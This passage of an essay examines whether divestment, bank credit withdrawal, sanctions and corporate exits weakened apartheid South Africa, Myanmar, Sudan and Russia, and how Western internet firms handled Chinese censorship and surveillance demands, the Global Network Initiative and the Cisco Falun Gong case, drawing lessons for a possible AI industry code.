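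Activists also helped to strengthen the code by refusing to accept it. If the protests had stopped in 1977, when companies agreed to desegregate their canteens, executives would have had little reason to agree to anything more. Because campaigners kept calling for complete withdrawal, each addition to the code looked cheaper to companies than leaving. An AI code would need a similar outside group that could cost companies money and wouldn't settle for the first version. Universities and pension funds could apply that pressure again if they owned enough of the companies.

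The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* objected that well-intended voluntary guidelines had become coercive. It warned that they could drive the more progressive American companies out of South Africa and so hurt the people they were supposed to help.

There is some evidence for this fear. *South African Disinvestment*, a statistical study of American companies in the country, found that those with a large share of their stock held by institutional investors were more willing to join fair-employment and social programmes. These companies were also more likely to leave, and less progressive employers replaced them. The investor pressure that led a company to follow the code could also persuade it that staying was not worth the trouble.

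## Did leaving weaken the governments concerned?

Campaigners against apartheid asked investors to sell shares, companies to leave South Africa and foreign states to impose sanctions. These measures put pressure on the South African government in different ways, though people often credit or dismiss them together. A university that sells its shares in a carmaker takes nothing directly from South Africa. If the carmaker sells its factory, the country loses a foreign owner's money and expertise but usually keeps the factory. Sanctions also stop companies that would rather keep trading. Foreign banks could also demand repayment of their loans, which seems to have hurt South Africa most.

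### What happened to share prices

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether the boycott of South Africa hurt the companies involved. They looked at announcements of pressure from lawmakers or shareholders, and at companies' announcements that they were leaving, and checked whether prices moved unusually. Economists call this method an event study. It compares a share's return around the time of the news with the return that the rest of the market would have led them to expect:

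abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*)

Here *R* is the share's return and *M* is the market's. The numbers *a* and *b* come from an earlier period and describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2, so the share normally rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. If the market rises 1 percent on the day a pension fund announces that it is selling, and the share rises only 0.7 percent, the abnormal return is −0.5 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a gain $50 million smaller than expected.

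One such result means little, because shares move for many reasons. If this share typically strays from its expected return by 1.5 percent a day, a fall of 0.5 percent could easily be chance. Averaging over 40 similar companies reduces the typical error to 1.5/√40, or about 0.24 percent, because unrelated movements partly cancel out. Averaging helps less when a single vote in Congress affects all 40 on the same day, because other news that day may also move them together.

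Teoh and colleagues found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attribute this to how little business the companies did there. If a company earned 1 percent of its profits in South Africa and lost all of that 1 percent, it would be worth roughly 1 percent less. News that raised the chance of that loss by 25 percentage points should lower the share price by 0.25 percent, which is about the size of the typical error in the example. An event study could easily miss an effect that small, and few chief executives would change their plans because of it.

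The economists also found weak evidence that institutions such as pension funds held more of a company's shares after it left South Africa. They thought the boycott mainly moved shares and operations from owners who cared about apartheid to others who cared less.

Share prices reflect what owners expect to gain or lose, which is a poor guide to what a government loses. A computer company that earned almost nothing in South Africa might still supply machines a ministry could not run without, so its departure could cripple the ministry while barely moving the company's share price. Prices also respond only to surprises, so they may not move when a company does what investors have expected for months. The result for South Africa's own markets is harder to dismiss, since investors there had the most to fear from a boycott that worked. Those markets did react badly to the trouble from foreign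 banks in August 1985.

### When the banks stopped lending

Activists had long seen foreign credit as South Africa's weak point. Investors rushed to withdraw their money after police killed black protesters at Sharpeville in 1960. According to Seidman, activists believed that only emergency loans from American and British banks had saved the country from collapse. In March 1965, students demonstrated outside Chase Manhattan in New York over its loans to South Africa. A week later the bank's chairman, George Champion, told shareholders, "We can't be responsible for the social affairs of a country."

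Twenty years later Chase helped to set off the crisis. The economist Brahima Coulibaly explains in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* that the way South Africa had borrowed by then gave its lenders unusual power. Foreigners had shifted their money from direct ownership to loans, perhaps to reduce their risk. In 1985 the country's foreign liabilities equalled nearly 70 percent of its annual output. Loans made up more than 60 percent of these liabilities, and 70 percent of the loans fell due within a year. These figures imply short-term loans worth almost 30 percent of annual output.

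A bank that held such a loan could leave by declining to renew it, without having to find a buyer or close anything. Protests and riots had spread since September 1984, when a new constitution gave coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of parliament but still excluded black people. American banks withdrew about $1 billion in the first half of 1985, and at the end of July Chase stopped renewing its loans. Any bank that took Chase's place would have faced the same risk, and each lender had a reason to get out before the others did. In late August the government closed the stock and currency markets for several days, then froze repayments on much of the country's foreign debt.

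Money still kept leaving South Africa. The US General Accounting Office estimated that $10.8 billion flowed out between January 1985 and June 1989, according to Coulibaly. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the country missed out on $8 billion in foreign investment between 1985 and 1991, or 3 percent of its output over those years.

To pay its lenders, South Africa had to earn more abroad than it spent there. Its current account, which measures this balance, went from a yearly deficit of about 2 percent of output to a surplus of 2.4 percent. This held back growth, because a growing economy needed more imported machinery and the country had less foreign currency to buy it with. In a now declassified assessment, CIA analysts thought South Africa's oil reserves would last at least six years under an embargo if it saved fuel and built another plant to make oil from coal. But they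 thought an effective embargo on machinery would probably cut growth severely, because the home market was too small to support much local production.

Coulibaly compares the years from 1985 to 1993 with the eight years before. Output per worker grew by 2.2 percent a year in the earlier period and 0.8 percent in the later one. On average, output was 9.5 percent lower than it would have been at the earlier growth rate, and investment was 25.6 percent lower. Coulibaly found similar results in a model economy with limited borrowing during the embargo and a tax on output to represent the departure of foreign investors.

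The model makes it plausible that lost credit caused the slump, but it cannot rule out the other possible causes Coulibaly lists: trade sanctions, political unrest, changes in South African policy and shocks from the world economy. The unrest is the hardest to rule out, because it helped to frighten the lenders and would probably have discouraged investment even if they had stayed. It is also hard to attribute the recovery after 1993 to renewed credit, because the embargo and apartheid ended at about the same time.

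In December 1986 the British research institute ODI concluded in *Sanctions and the South African economy* that South Africa's only medium-term option was to negotiate political reform. By then the government had answered unrest with a nationwide state of emergency, and it did not release Nelson Mandela until February 1990. A document the United Nations circulated in 1989 still described financial sanctions, particularly limits on trade credit, as the most promising tool, because South Africa would soon have to renegotiate its debts.

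### What sanctions by law added

Arab oil producers declared an embargo on South Africa in November 1973, but Iran kept selling it oil and the embargo failed (Evenett 2002, *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports*). In most of the sanctions that followed in 1985 and 1986, states instead refused to buy South African exports.

The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which the US Congress passed over President Reagan's veto in October 1986, banned imports of South African iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products. It also banned goods from state-owned firms, unless the American military needed them as strategic materials. Japan stopped buying iron and steel but kept buying iron ore and coal. The countries imposing sanctions also found some goods hard to replace, and they tended to exempt those goods.

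Evenett estimates how much trade the sanctions stopped with a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. In simplified form:

imports = (1 − *s*) × (*Y*₁*Y*₂ / *W*) × *F*

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the two countries' national incomes, and *W* is the world's. *F* stands for distance, prices and other obstacles to trade. The variable *s* is the share of the exporter's output that sanctions shut out, so it is 0 without sanctions. Evenett compared eight rich countries' imports from South Africa with their imports from 30 other middle-income economies in each year from 1978 to 1999.

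The American law appeared to do the most damage, cutting American imports from South Africa by a third, when a few pairs of countries with unusually large or small trade were excluded. With those pairs included, the European Community's sanctions appeared to do the most. The one-third estimate would also include the effect of any American importers dropping South African suppliers for their own reasons.

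Even if one country cuts its purchases by a third, the effect on total exports can be modest. If the United States had bought a tenth of South Africa's exports, for example, such a cut would have reduced the total by 3.3 percent, less whatever exporters sold elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the sanctions, maintained in *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* that most producers had found new markets. It also thought sanctions had briefly stimulated the economy, as local firms began to make what the country used to import. CIA analysts had written in *South Africa* that limited sanctions might bring an initial spurt of growth and slower growth later.

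American imports from South Africa did not recover after President Bush lifted the sanctions in July 1991. Evenett suggests that buyers and sellers who have paid to build a new trading relationship do not simply return to the old one. If so, a promise to lift sanctions or a company's offer to return gives a government less reason to reform than it seems to.

In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), the economist Philip Levy thinks sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid. He points to their limited economic cost and the long gap between the sanctions and the change of government. He gives more weight to black South Africans' own opposition, the growing cost of apartheid and the collapse of the communist bloc. Because sanctions came before the change of government, he cannot rule them out as a cause, but he believes their main effect was psychological.

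Evenett describes this as an argument about trade sanctions imposed by states. It is less convincing about the banks, which stopped lending more than a year before Congress acted and left the government unable to pay its debts on time. Even so, it is a useful caution against giving foreigners too much of the credit, since the lenders were frightened largely by a revolt that South Africans had already begun.

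### Who took over the South African factories

Between 350 and 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa in January 1984. By mid-1988 only 136 remained, according to figures Coulibaly collected. Many of the businesses stayed in the country under new owners. The Heritage Foundation complained that American companies had sold their plants to South African businessmen at fire-sale prices. The buyers had not signed Sullivan's code, and in the case Reid Weedon described, the new owner dropped its programmes immediately.

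IBM announced in October 1986 that it would sell its subsidiary to a new company created to benefit local employees. The new company kept selling IBM computers, so South African customers lost little. The Anti-Apartheid Act restricted the government's supply more, because it banned computer exports to the police, the army and the agencies that enforced apartheid. IBM could have left the country or imposed such a restriction without doing both.

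### Burma and Sudan

The Burmese army refused to hand over power after losing the 1990 election, and during the 1990s campaigners organised a boycott modelled on the one against apartheid. PepsiCo left after protests on American campuses, and several clothing companies stopped buying from Burmese factories. These departures did the generals little harm, since other companies could bottle soft drinks.

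Gas mattered much more to Myanmar's military rulers, because it earned foreign currency. Texaco of the United States gave up its share of the Yetagun offshore field in 1997, and Premier Oil of Britain took over as operator. Campaigners then targeted Premier, which agreed to leave in 2002 and was replaced by Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company. Each change left the field with owners whose shareholders were less likely to object to the army's conduct, while the gas continued to flow to Thailand. Total of France and Unocal of California, the main Western investors in a neighbouring field, stayed through these years.

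Sudan's case was similar. Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, owned a quarter of a consortium that pumped oil in the country's south during a civil war. Human rights groups accused the government of driving people from their homes around the oilfields and spending oil revenue on weapons. After several pension funds sold their shares in Talisman, the company sold its stake in 2003 to the foreign arm of India's state oil company. Chinese and Malaysian state companies already owned most of the rest.

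Talisman's withdrawal met the campaigners' demand, but it's hard to see how it weakened the government. The wells and the pipeline were already in place, and the remaining partners knew how to run them. Talisman might have weakened the government more by withdrawing in the 1990s, while the consortium was still raising money and building the pipeline, although another investor might have stepped in then too.

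### How many companies left Russia

Western governments imposed sanctions within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and hundreds of companies announced that they would leave. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, checked how many had done so. According to the University of St. Gallen (2023), they began with 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 group of rich democracies, which together owned 2,405 Russian subsidiaries. By the end of November 2022, 8.5 percent of the companies had divested at least one subsidiary.

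The two researchers did not count promises or suspensions as exits, since a suspended business may still pay wages and taxes. *A reality check on divestment from Russia*, their article in IPS Journal, says other readings of the evidence could support an exit rate anywhere from 5 to 13 percent. Among American companies, 15.8 percent had left, compared with 5.3 percent of German ones. Companies that left tended to be less profitable than those that stayed.

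Later counts are very different, partly because more companies have left and partly because the researchers counted different things. KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks about 4,300 companies and organisations, some of which only traded with Russia. Its latest figures are in the *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026). The Russian consulting firm Kept counted only large companies from countries that Moscow calls "unfriendly", according to Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*.

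| Count | Companies covered | Share that had left |
|---|---|---|
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | 1,404 EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries | 8.5% (at least one subsidiary) |
| Kyiv Independent, end of 2024 | About 300 large companies from "unfriendly" countries | 62% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | About 4,300 companies and organisations | 13.1% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026, weighted by 2021 revenue | 1,646 companies with financial data | 35.9% |

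The revenue figure is the most useful for judging the economic effect, because one carmaker matters more than a dozen small consultancies. By that measure, a little over a third of foreign business had gone. Exits have now nearly stopped, falling from 202 deals in 2022 to 23 in 2025 by Kept's count, according to Russia.Post's *Exits of Foreign Firms from the Russian Market Down to a Trickle* (2026).

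### Who profited from the exits

The Russian government made leaving expensive. A departing company now needs permission from a government commission and must sell for at least 60 percent less than the business is worth. The buyer must also pay the treasury a "voluntary contribution" of 35 percent of the market value. For a business worth $100 million, the seller gets at most $40 million and the state gets $35 million. The seller's money goes into a restricted account, and the commission rarely lets it leave the country.

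A withdrawal on these terms gives money to the government it is meant to punish. Kennan Institute's *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Kirill Shamiev, estimates that the system brought the state budget nearly $10 billion. Foreign companies that stayed also paid the state at least $20 billion in taxes in 2024, according to KSE Institute. A company that closes its business stops paying these taxes, but when a company sells, the new owner usually continues to pay them. Of the 183 large companies that Kept recorded as having left, only 14 had shut down or suspended their operations, while at least 160 had passed the business to Russian companies, local managers or joint-venture partners.

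Some estimates of Russia's losses may overstate the damage to its economy. KSE Institute calculated that in two years Russia lost $125 billion in revenue from Western companies, equal to 5.6 percent of its output. That is a fair measure of how far the foreign sector shrank. But when a Russian buys a foreign-owned factory, its sales can drop out of the foreign total even if it makes as much as before.

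The exits also gave the Kremlin property to hand out. Shamiev describes how the Arnest Group, whose owner is reportedly close to a deputy prime minister, bought the Russian businesses of Heineken, Unilever and the can maker Ball with loans from state banks. Arnest's revenue almost quadrupled in under two years. The brewer Carlsberg tried to sell assets worth about $1 billion, but the state took control of them and arrested local managers. Carlsberg eventually got about $320 million. Volkswagen's plant went to a car dealer who supplied the security agencies, according to Russian Life's *Russia's Discounted Empire* (2026). OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* describes such cheap purchases as a key way people close to the Kremlin have enriched themselves.

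Some sellers kept the option to return. Renault and Nissan sold their car assets to a state institute for a symbolic €1, but Renault kept the right to buy its share back within six years, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported. Other companies sold to their own managers, who kept the old suppliers and licences. Russian officials called these deals "cosmetic exits".

Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts, may have done harm by selling its Russian plant. The buyer had business ties to the group that owns GAZ, a manufacturer of military trucks. Shamiev writes that within weeks the new owner announced plans to supply GAZ with Schaeffler parts again, which sanctions were supposed to prevent. A company that wanted to weaken the Russian army would have done better to keep the plant and leave it idle, if the authorities had allowed it.

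### What the new owners could not replace

Many buyers gained less than they expected, despite discounts on this scale. The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, compared the accounts of 92 businesses that foreign owners sold in 2022–24. Their combined revenue was 2.3 trillion roubles in both 2021 and 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Former foreign companies in Russia lag economy despite ownership transfers* (2026). Prices rose by about 50 percent over those years, so revenue fell by a third in real terms. Combined profit fell by 20 percent before adjusting for inflation.

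The losses varied widely between industries. Revenue at the formerly foreign-owned carmakers fell from 511.5 billion roubles to 35.1 billion. The buyers owned the buildings, robots and assembly lines but could not get the parts, and Chinese manufacturers were less willing than expected to use the plants. Bosch's former appliance factory near St Petersburg now assembles refrigerators from Chinese components. It made a profit in 2025, but its revenue was less than 1 percent of what it had been in 2021.

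Makers of consumer goods did far better. Their revenue rose by 35 percent, though after inflation it fell by about 10 percent. The former British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands businesses kept the rights to their cigarette brands and stopped sending money to their former parent companies. Carlsberg's former brewery, Baltika, also grew. It already had the brewing equipment and the customers, and Russian or Chinese suppliers can provide most of what else a brewer needs.

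Restaurants and shops seemed to do best, with revenue up 75 percent, but about four fifths of the increase came from the former McDonald's chain, partly because its new owner merged the accounts of four companies into one. Without that chain's contribution, the increase would have been about 15 percent, well below inflation.

When car manufacturing collapsed, Russia lost factories and jobs and became more dependent on China. Chinese carmakers took over the market with imports, according to Russian Life, so the collapse hurt drivers less and did not leave them short of cars. South Africa could make oil from coal and find other buyers for its steel, but it could not print dollars, and in 1985 it had no comparable replacement for its lenders.

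A government can also choose which companies can leave. In October 2022, President Putin banned 45 foreign banks from disposing of their Russian assets without his personal approval. Rulers with this power will presumably be quickest to approve the exits that harm them least. Counts of completed exits may therefore overrepresent companies that Russia could do without, and be a poor guide to what would happen if the others left.

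A model that an AI company runs on its own servers is like the imported car parts, while a data centre with working chips is more like the brewery. A new owner could run the data centre for years, but would eventually need replacement chips and might have trouble buying them.

Economic damage may not change what a government does. Shamiev believes that sanctions have made Russia's war more expensive and its weapons harder to produce, but that Russia has also built networks of intermediaries that will protect it from future pressure. Russia was still fighting more than four years after the invasion. South Africa's rulers gave way after a slump probably no worse than many that other authoritarian governments have survived, but they also faced an organised majority at home that wanted them gone. Foreign lenders could make apartheid harder to finance, but they could not have created that opposition.

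## Could internet firms in censoring states refuse what they were asked?

A company that stays in a repressive market will eventually receive an order it would rather refuse. Since the early 2000s, Chinese officials have told foreign internet firms to identify users, hide search results and remove apps. The firms could refuse more of these orders than they sometimes admitted, but their ability to refuse often depended on choices they had made before the order came, especially where to store users' data.

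### How Yahoo helped to jail a journalist

In April 2004, Communist Party officials told Chinese editors how to handle the coming 15th anniversary of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing. Shi Tao, a journalist at a business newspaper in Changsha, used his Yahoo email account to send notes on these instructions to a pro-democracy website in New York. Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded the account's registration details, login records and messages. Yahoo's Beijing office handed them over. Police arrested Shi that November, and in April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for revealing state secrets. The judges cited Yahoo's information in their verdict.

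Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress in February 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The next year the Dui Hua Foundation, which works on behalf of Chinese prisoners, published the bureau's order, and Callahan apologised to Congress. The order listed the suspected crime as providing state secrets to foreigners. Chinese prosecutors had often used that charge against journalists and dissidents, so an experienced lawyer could have guessed from the order alone that the case was political.

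Even so, refusing would not have been safe. Callahan testified that Yahoo's employees in China could have gone to prison for disobeying. Yahoo had the most freedom to choose years earlier, when it decided to offer email through a local business that the police could command.

In 2005 Yahoo handed that business to Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, in a deal that gave Yahoo about 40 percent of Alibaba's shares. The sale ended Yahoo's day-to-day control of the service but did not protect its users, because the same police could now make their demands of a Chinese owner.

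### Keeping data out of reach

Google promised Congress in 2006 that it would not host email or blogs in China, and it kept that promise. The police therefore could not get users' email simply by sending an order to an office in Beijing, but storing it abroad did not make it safe. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, apparently to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. By Google's account, the hackers reached only two accounts and saw details such as subject lines, but no messages. Someone had also got into dozens of other activists' accounts, probably by tricking the users or infecting their computers.

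Yahoo eventually took the same precaution. Before it expanded its blogging service in Vietnam, it studied the risks to users and decided to run the service from Singapore. Vietnamese police could still ask for a blogger's details, but they could not get them by threatening to arrest an employee in Hanoi.

China has since made this much harder. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 requires operators of important networks to store Chinese users' personal data inside the country, and other rules require foreign cloud services to work through a Chinese partner. In February 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, which hold photos, contacts and backups, to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also moved the encryption keys to China. The Chinese authorities could then use their own legal system to get this data, instead of having to go through the American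 one.

Apple warned customers so that they could close their accounts, and it says that it controls the keys and has built no secret way in for the government. These measures protect users from casual snooping by the partner company, but not when Chinese law requires Apple to produce their data. Apple was also badly placed to refuse, because it made nearly all its iPhones in China and earned about a fifth of its revenue there.

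### Censoring less than the government wanted

On the last day of 2005, Microsoft deleted the blog of Zhao Jing, a Chinese journalist who wrote as Michael Anti and had supported a protest by newspaper staff in Beijing. Microsoft deleted it from servers in the United States, so nobody in any country could read it. After heavy criticism, Microsoft announced a narrower policy in January 2006. It would block access to a blog only when it received a legally binding order, and only in the country that gave the order, and it would tell readers there why the blog was missing.

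Google also told users of Google.cn when it had removed search results. Officials did not close the site over these notices, which suggests they would tolerate some openness about censorship. In 2008 Nart Villeneuve, a Canadian researcher, compared the Chinese search engines of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo with Baidu and found that the foreign engines censored somewhat less. The four companies also blocked quite different websites, so they can't all have been working from a single government list.

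The Chinese system leaves companies to decide much of what to censor. According to *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, officials hold companies responsible for whatever appears on their services and can fine them or revoke their licences. The written rules are often vague. Regulations from 1997 list nine kinds of forbidden content, including rumours and "feudal superstitions", and a 2019 list for short videos has 21, including anything that harms the nation's image. A company that blocks too little may lose its business, which is a greater risk than annoying some users by blocking too much, so most will block more than the law requires. A brave company could, however, use the same vagueness to block less.

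China's demands on Google grew. In 2009 officials accused the company of spreading pornography and made it restrict some search features. After the hacking attack, Google said it would no longer censor and spent two months asking the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine. The government refused, and in March 2010 Google began sending its Chinese visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site, where the state's own filters blocked sensitive searches. Google could afford to leave because China provided only a small share of its revenue.

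Google later tried to return to China on worse terms. In 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a search app that would block subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. A prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers, which would have made it easy for the police to find out who had searched for what. Vice later reported that the plan was widely criticized. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and a Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. The employees seem to have stopped a product that Google's leaders were willing to build, though the company had no assurance that Beijing would allow it to launch.

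### Did Bing censor less than Baidu?

After Google left, Microsoft's Bing became the main foreign search engine in China. If Google's old argument were right, Bing should have shown Chinese users more than Baidu did. Citizen Lab tested this in a 2023 study of eight search services available in China.

An empty results page may mean censorship or just that nothing matches the search. The researchers therefore wrote searches that were certain to return results on an uncensored engine. When one returned nothing, they removed parts of the text until they knew exactly which words, alone or in combination, had triggered the censorship. They also looked for milder censorship, in which the engine still shows results but only from approved sources.

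The team found more than 60,000 separate rules across the eight services. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's rules on political subjects were broader and affected more results. On average, Bing also withheld results from more websites.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a search engine censors. A hypothetical engine with 1,000 rules that each block one search in a million would censor 1,000 searches in a million, while one with 100 rules that each block 50 would censor 5,000. A single rule can block every search that includes a person's name, but it takes many rules to block the name only when it appears with "arrest", "protest" and other specific words.

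Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully. Citizen Lab could observe what Bing blocked but not why, so the study cannot show whether Microsoft was following direct orders or being too cautious. Comparing censorship rules also leaves out other benefits to users, such as finding pages in English, which Bing may have done better than Baidu. But the result is evidence against assuming that an American company will censor less than a Chinese one.

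Citizen Lab also points out that a search engine can censor in ways that China's national firewall cannot. Because most web traffic is now encrypted, the firewall usually has to block a whole website or none of it. A search engine receives each query, so it can hide a site from searches on sensitive subjects and show it for others. The firewall also produces a connection error, which suggests to the user that someone has blocked the page. When a search engine leaves a page out, the user may never learn that it exists. A chatbot can hide even more because it composes a single answer instead of listing sources, which is a reason to worry about censorship in a version of ChatGPT customised for a repressive state.

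### One concession after another

LinkedIn, the American professional network, opened a Chinese site in 2014. Its chief executive, Jeff Weiner, said the company disagreed with censorship and would restrict content only as far as the government required. Within months LinkedIn was hiding posts about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, at first even from readers outside China.

LinkedIn stopped accepting new members in China for a time in March 2021, after Chinese regulators criticised it for failing to control political content. Later that year it blocked the profiles of several foreign journalists and academics inside China. In October it announced that it would close the Chinese site, citing a harder operating environment and stricter rules. It replaced the site with InCareer, an app that listed jobs but did not let people post or share anything. Microsoft, which had owned LinkedIn since 2016,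 closed InCareer in August 2023.

Weiner's condition gave LinkedIn no reason to stop, although it sounded restrictive. A company that promises to censor only what the government requires can censor more each time the government requires more. Sullivan, by contrast, had named a date and the laws he wanted South Africa to repeal.

Apple has made concessions for even longer. It removed the New York Times app from its Chinese store in late 2016, and in 2017 it removed 674 apps for virtual private networks, which people use to get around the firewall. In October 2019 it withdrew an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, a day after a Communist Party newspaper attacked the company. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads on the orders of China's internet regulator.

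Apple publishes the number of app removals that governments request, which is more than many companies do. But its own design made these requests effective, because Chinese iPhone owners can normally install apps only from Apple's store, so the government needs just one company to obey. Android users in China can install apps from many stores or directly from websites, so censors have to do more to block an app.

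### The Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched a shared code, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in October 2008 with the backing of human rights groups and academics, according to Converge Digest's *Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft Vow to Defend Human Rights Online* (2008). Its principles cover freedom of expression and privacy, and include much of what Google and Microsoft had already tried. Under them, companies should ask officials to put demands in writing and state the legal basis, read the demands narrowly, tell users when the law allows it, and study the risks before they enter a country or store data there.

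Some governments avoid issuing written orders that a company could question or publish. In 2025 Ooredoo, a telephone company majority-owned by the Qatari government, blocked the gaming platform Roblox under an unpublished directive. Ranking Digital Rights, which compares technology companies' policies, argues that such a block leaves users with no one to hold responsible. A code that relies on paperwork has little effect in such cases, particularly when the government owns the company.

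The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has grown well beyond its founders. Its *GNI Annual Report 2024* counts 106 members in 36 jurisdictions, including companies, investors, academics and campaign groups. None of the 18 members that joined that year was a company.

GNI checks each company every two or three years, in these steps:

1. An independent assessor whom GNI has accredited reviews the company's policies and a set of real cases, such as demands to block a site or identify a user.
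2. A task force, drawn at random from a committee of GNI members, discusses the assessor's report with the company and makes an initial judgement.
3. GNI's board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to carry out the principles, with improvement over time.

Before 2024, the board alone judged the companies. In the cycle that covered 2021 and 2022, assessors held 114 interviews and examined 88 cases at 11 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Yahoo. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) records that all 11 passed. The board also gave every company recommendations.

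This is a better check than Sullivan's code had. Arthur D. Little relied largely on managers' questionnaires, while GNI's assessors read internal documents and question staff, and campaigners take part in the judgement. But the standard is about effort, so a company could follow every procedure in good faith and still hand over someone like Shi Tao. Outsiders also cannot check the verdicts properly, because much of the evidence is confidential. That is reasonable, since publishing a secret order might break local law or endanger staff, but it means that readers have to trust the board. In 2024 companies held six of the board's twelve ordinary seats, including one each for Google and Meta, which were both due for assessment in the next cycle.

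Critics raised similar objections from the start. Reporters Without Borders refused to endorse the principles in 2008, warning that another case like Shi Tao's could still happen. Amnesty International, which had helped with the early talks, also stayed out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. It said it could no longer vouch for a process in which secrecy laws stopped companies from telling other members what they had been forced to do.

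A company can also avoid assessment by not joining the Global Network Initiative. The initiative's *Assessment FAQ* lists 15 companies for the cycle that began in 2024. They include three large AI developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Apple, Cisco, OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are also absent from the membership news that the initiative published between September and mid-November 2026, so it seems that no company whose main business is AI models has joined.

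The only company GNI welcomed in those months was AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, which makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic. The US Commerce Department had put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in February 2024 because Egypt used its products to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine promised to reform, and the department took it off the list that October. AppLogic reports that it finished leaving more than 20 non-democracies at the end of 2025. The company joined a voluntary code after the US government had threatened its supplies, much as companies had signed Sullivan's code when they feared sanctions.

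GNI's founders wrote its principles mainly for companies that hold users' messages or posts. GNI now adapts its assessments for makers of network equipment, such as Nokia and Ericsson, and an AI company would need a similar adaptation. A government could use a model to sort its own police files without demanding user data from the developer, so rules about answering such demands would not apply.

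### The case against Cisco

Falun Gong is a Chinese spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999 and has persecuted since. In 2011 some of its followers sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, in a federal court in California. They accused the company of helping to build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the police used to find them.

The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) describes these allegations at length. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build the system, so officials invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco's marketing materials in China allegedly promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its internal files allegedly repeated the party's derogatory language about the movement. Its engineers in San Jose then allegedly designed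 tools that recognised followers by how they used the internet. The followers said that interrogators used information from the system while torturing them. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes a brief in which one man said that officials had poured ice water on him and brought up a website he had created anonymously.

Cisco has always denied customising its equipment for surveillance or censorship in China, and says it sold China the same standard equipment it sells everywhere. An internal Cisco presentation from 2002, which became public in 2008, listed combating the "Falun Gong evil religion" among the goals of China's Golden Shield. Cisco answered that its employee had only been repeating what Chinese officials said.

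Under the UN principles, the disagreement over customisation affects whether Cisco contributed to the abuse or was only linked to it. No court has settled the facts. A district judge dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived most of it in 2023, and Cisco took it to the Supreme Court before any trial.

The followers relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture, and one follower, an American citizen, sued two Cisco executives under it. On 23 June 2026 the court ruled for Cisco on both claims.

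### Why the judges disagreed

Six of the nine justices held that the 1789 law gives courts the power to hear certain cases but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the Supreme Court had allowed judges to recognise new rights to sue in rare cases, if nations clearly accepted the rule and allowing a lawsuit seemed prudent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that Congress should decide whether to create such rights. In a suit like this one, an American judge must rule on crimes by a foreign government, which could upset relations with it. Under the court's recent decisions, one good reason to think Congress might not want such suits is enough to stop a judge from allowing them, and Barrett thought there would always be one in these cases.

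The majority left in place only three offences that 18th-century English law recognised: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct (a promise of protected passage). Since the courts could not create a right to sue for persecution or torture, nobody could sue under the law for helping with them either.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Congress of 1789 had expected judges to apply international law without waiting for further legislation. She cited opinions from the 1790s in which American officials thought the statute covered other wrongs, including the abduction of slaves from Spanish and French territory. She also thought the foreign policy worry was weak in this case, because Congress and the State Department had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the suit, though it had objected to an earlier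 one. A judge could, in her view, dismiss a particular case if it threatened American diplomacy.

The court was less divided on the torture law. The majority reasoned that Congress would have mentioned "aiding and abetting" if it had meant to impose liability for it. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented on the older law, agreed that this one does not cover those who help. Only Sotomayor disagreed, because she thought that a company which knowingly equips a torture chamber "subjects" the victims to torture in the ordinary sense of the word.

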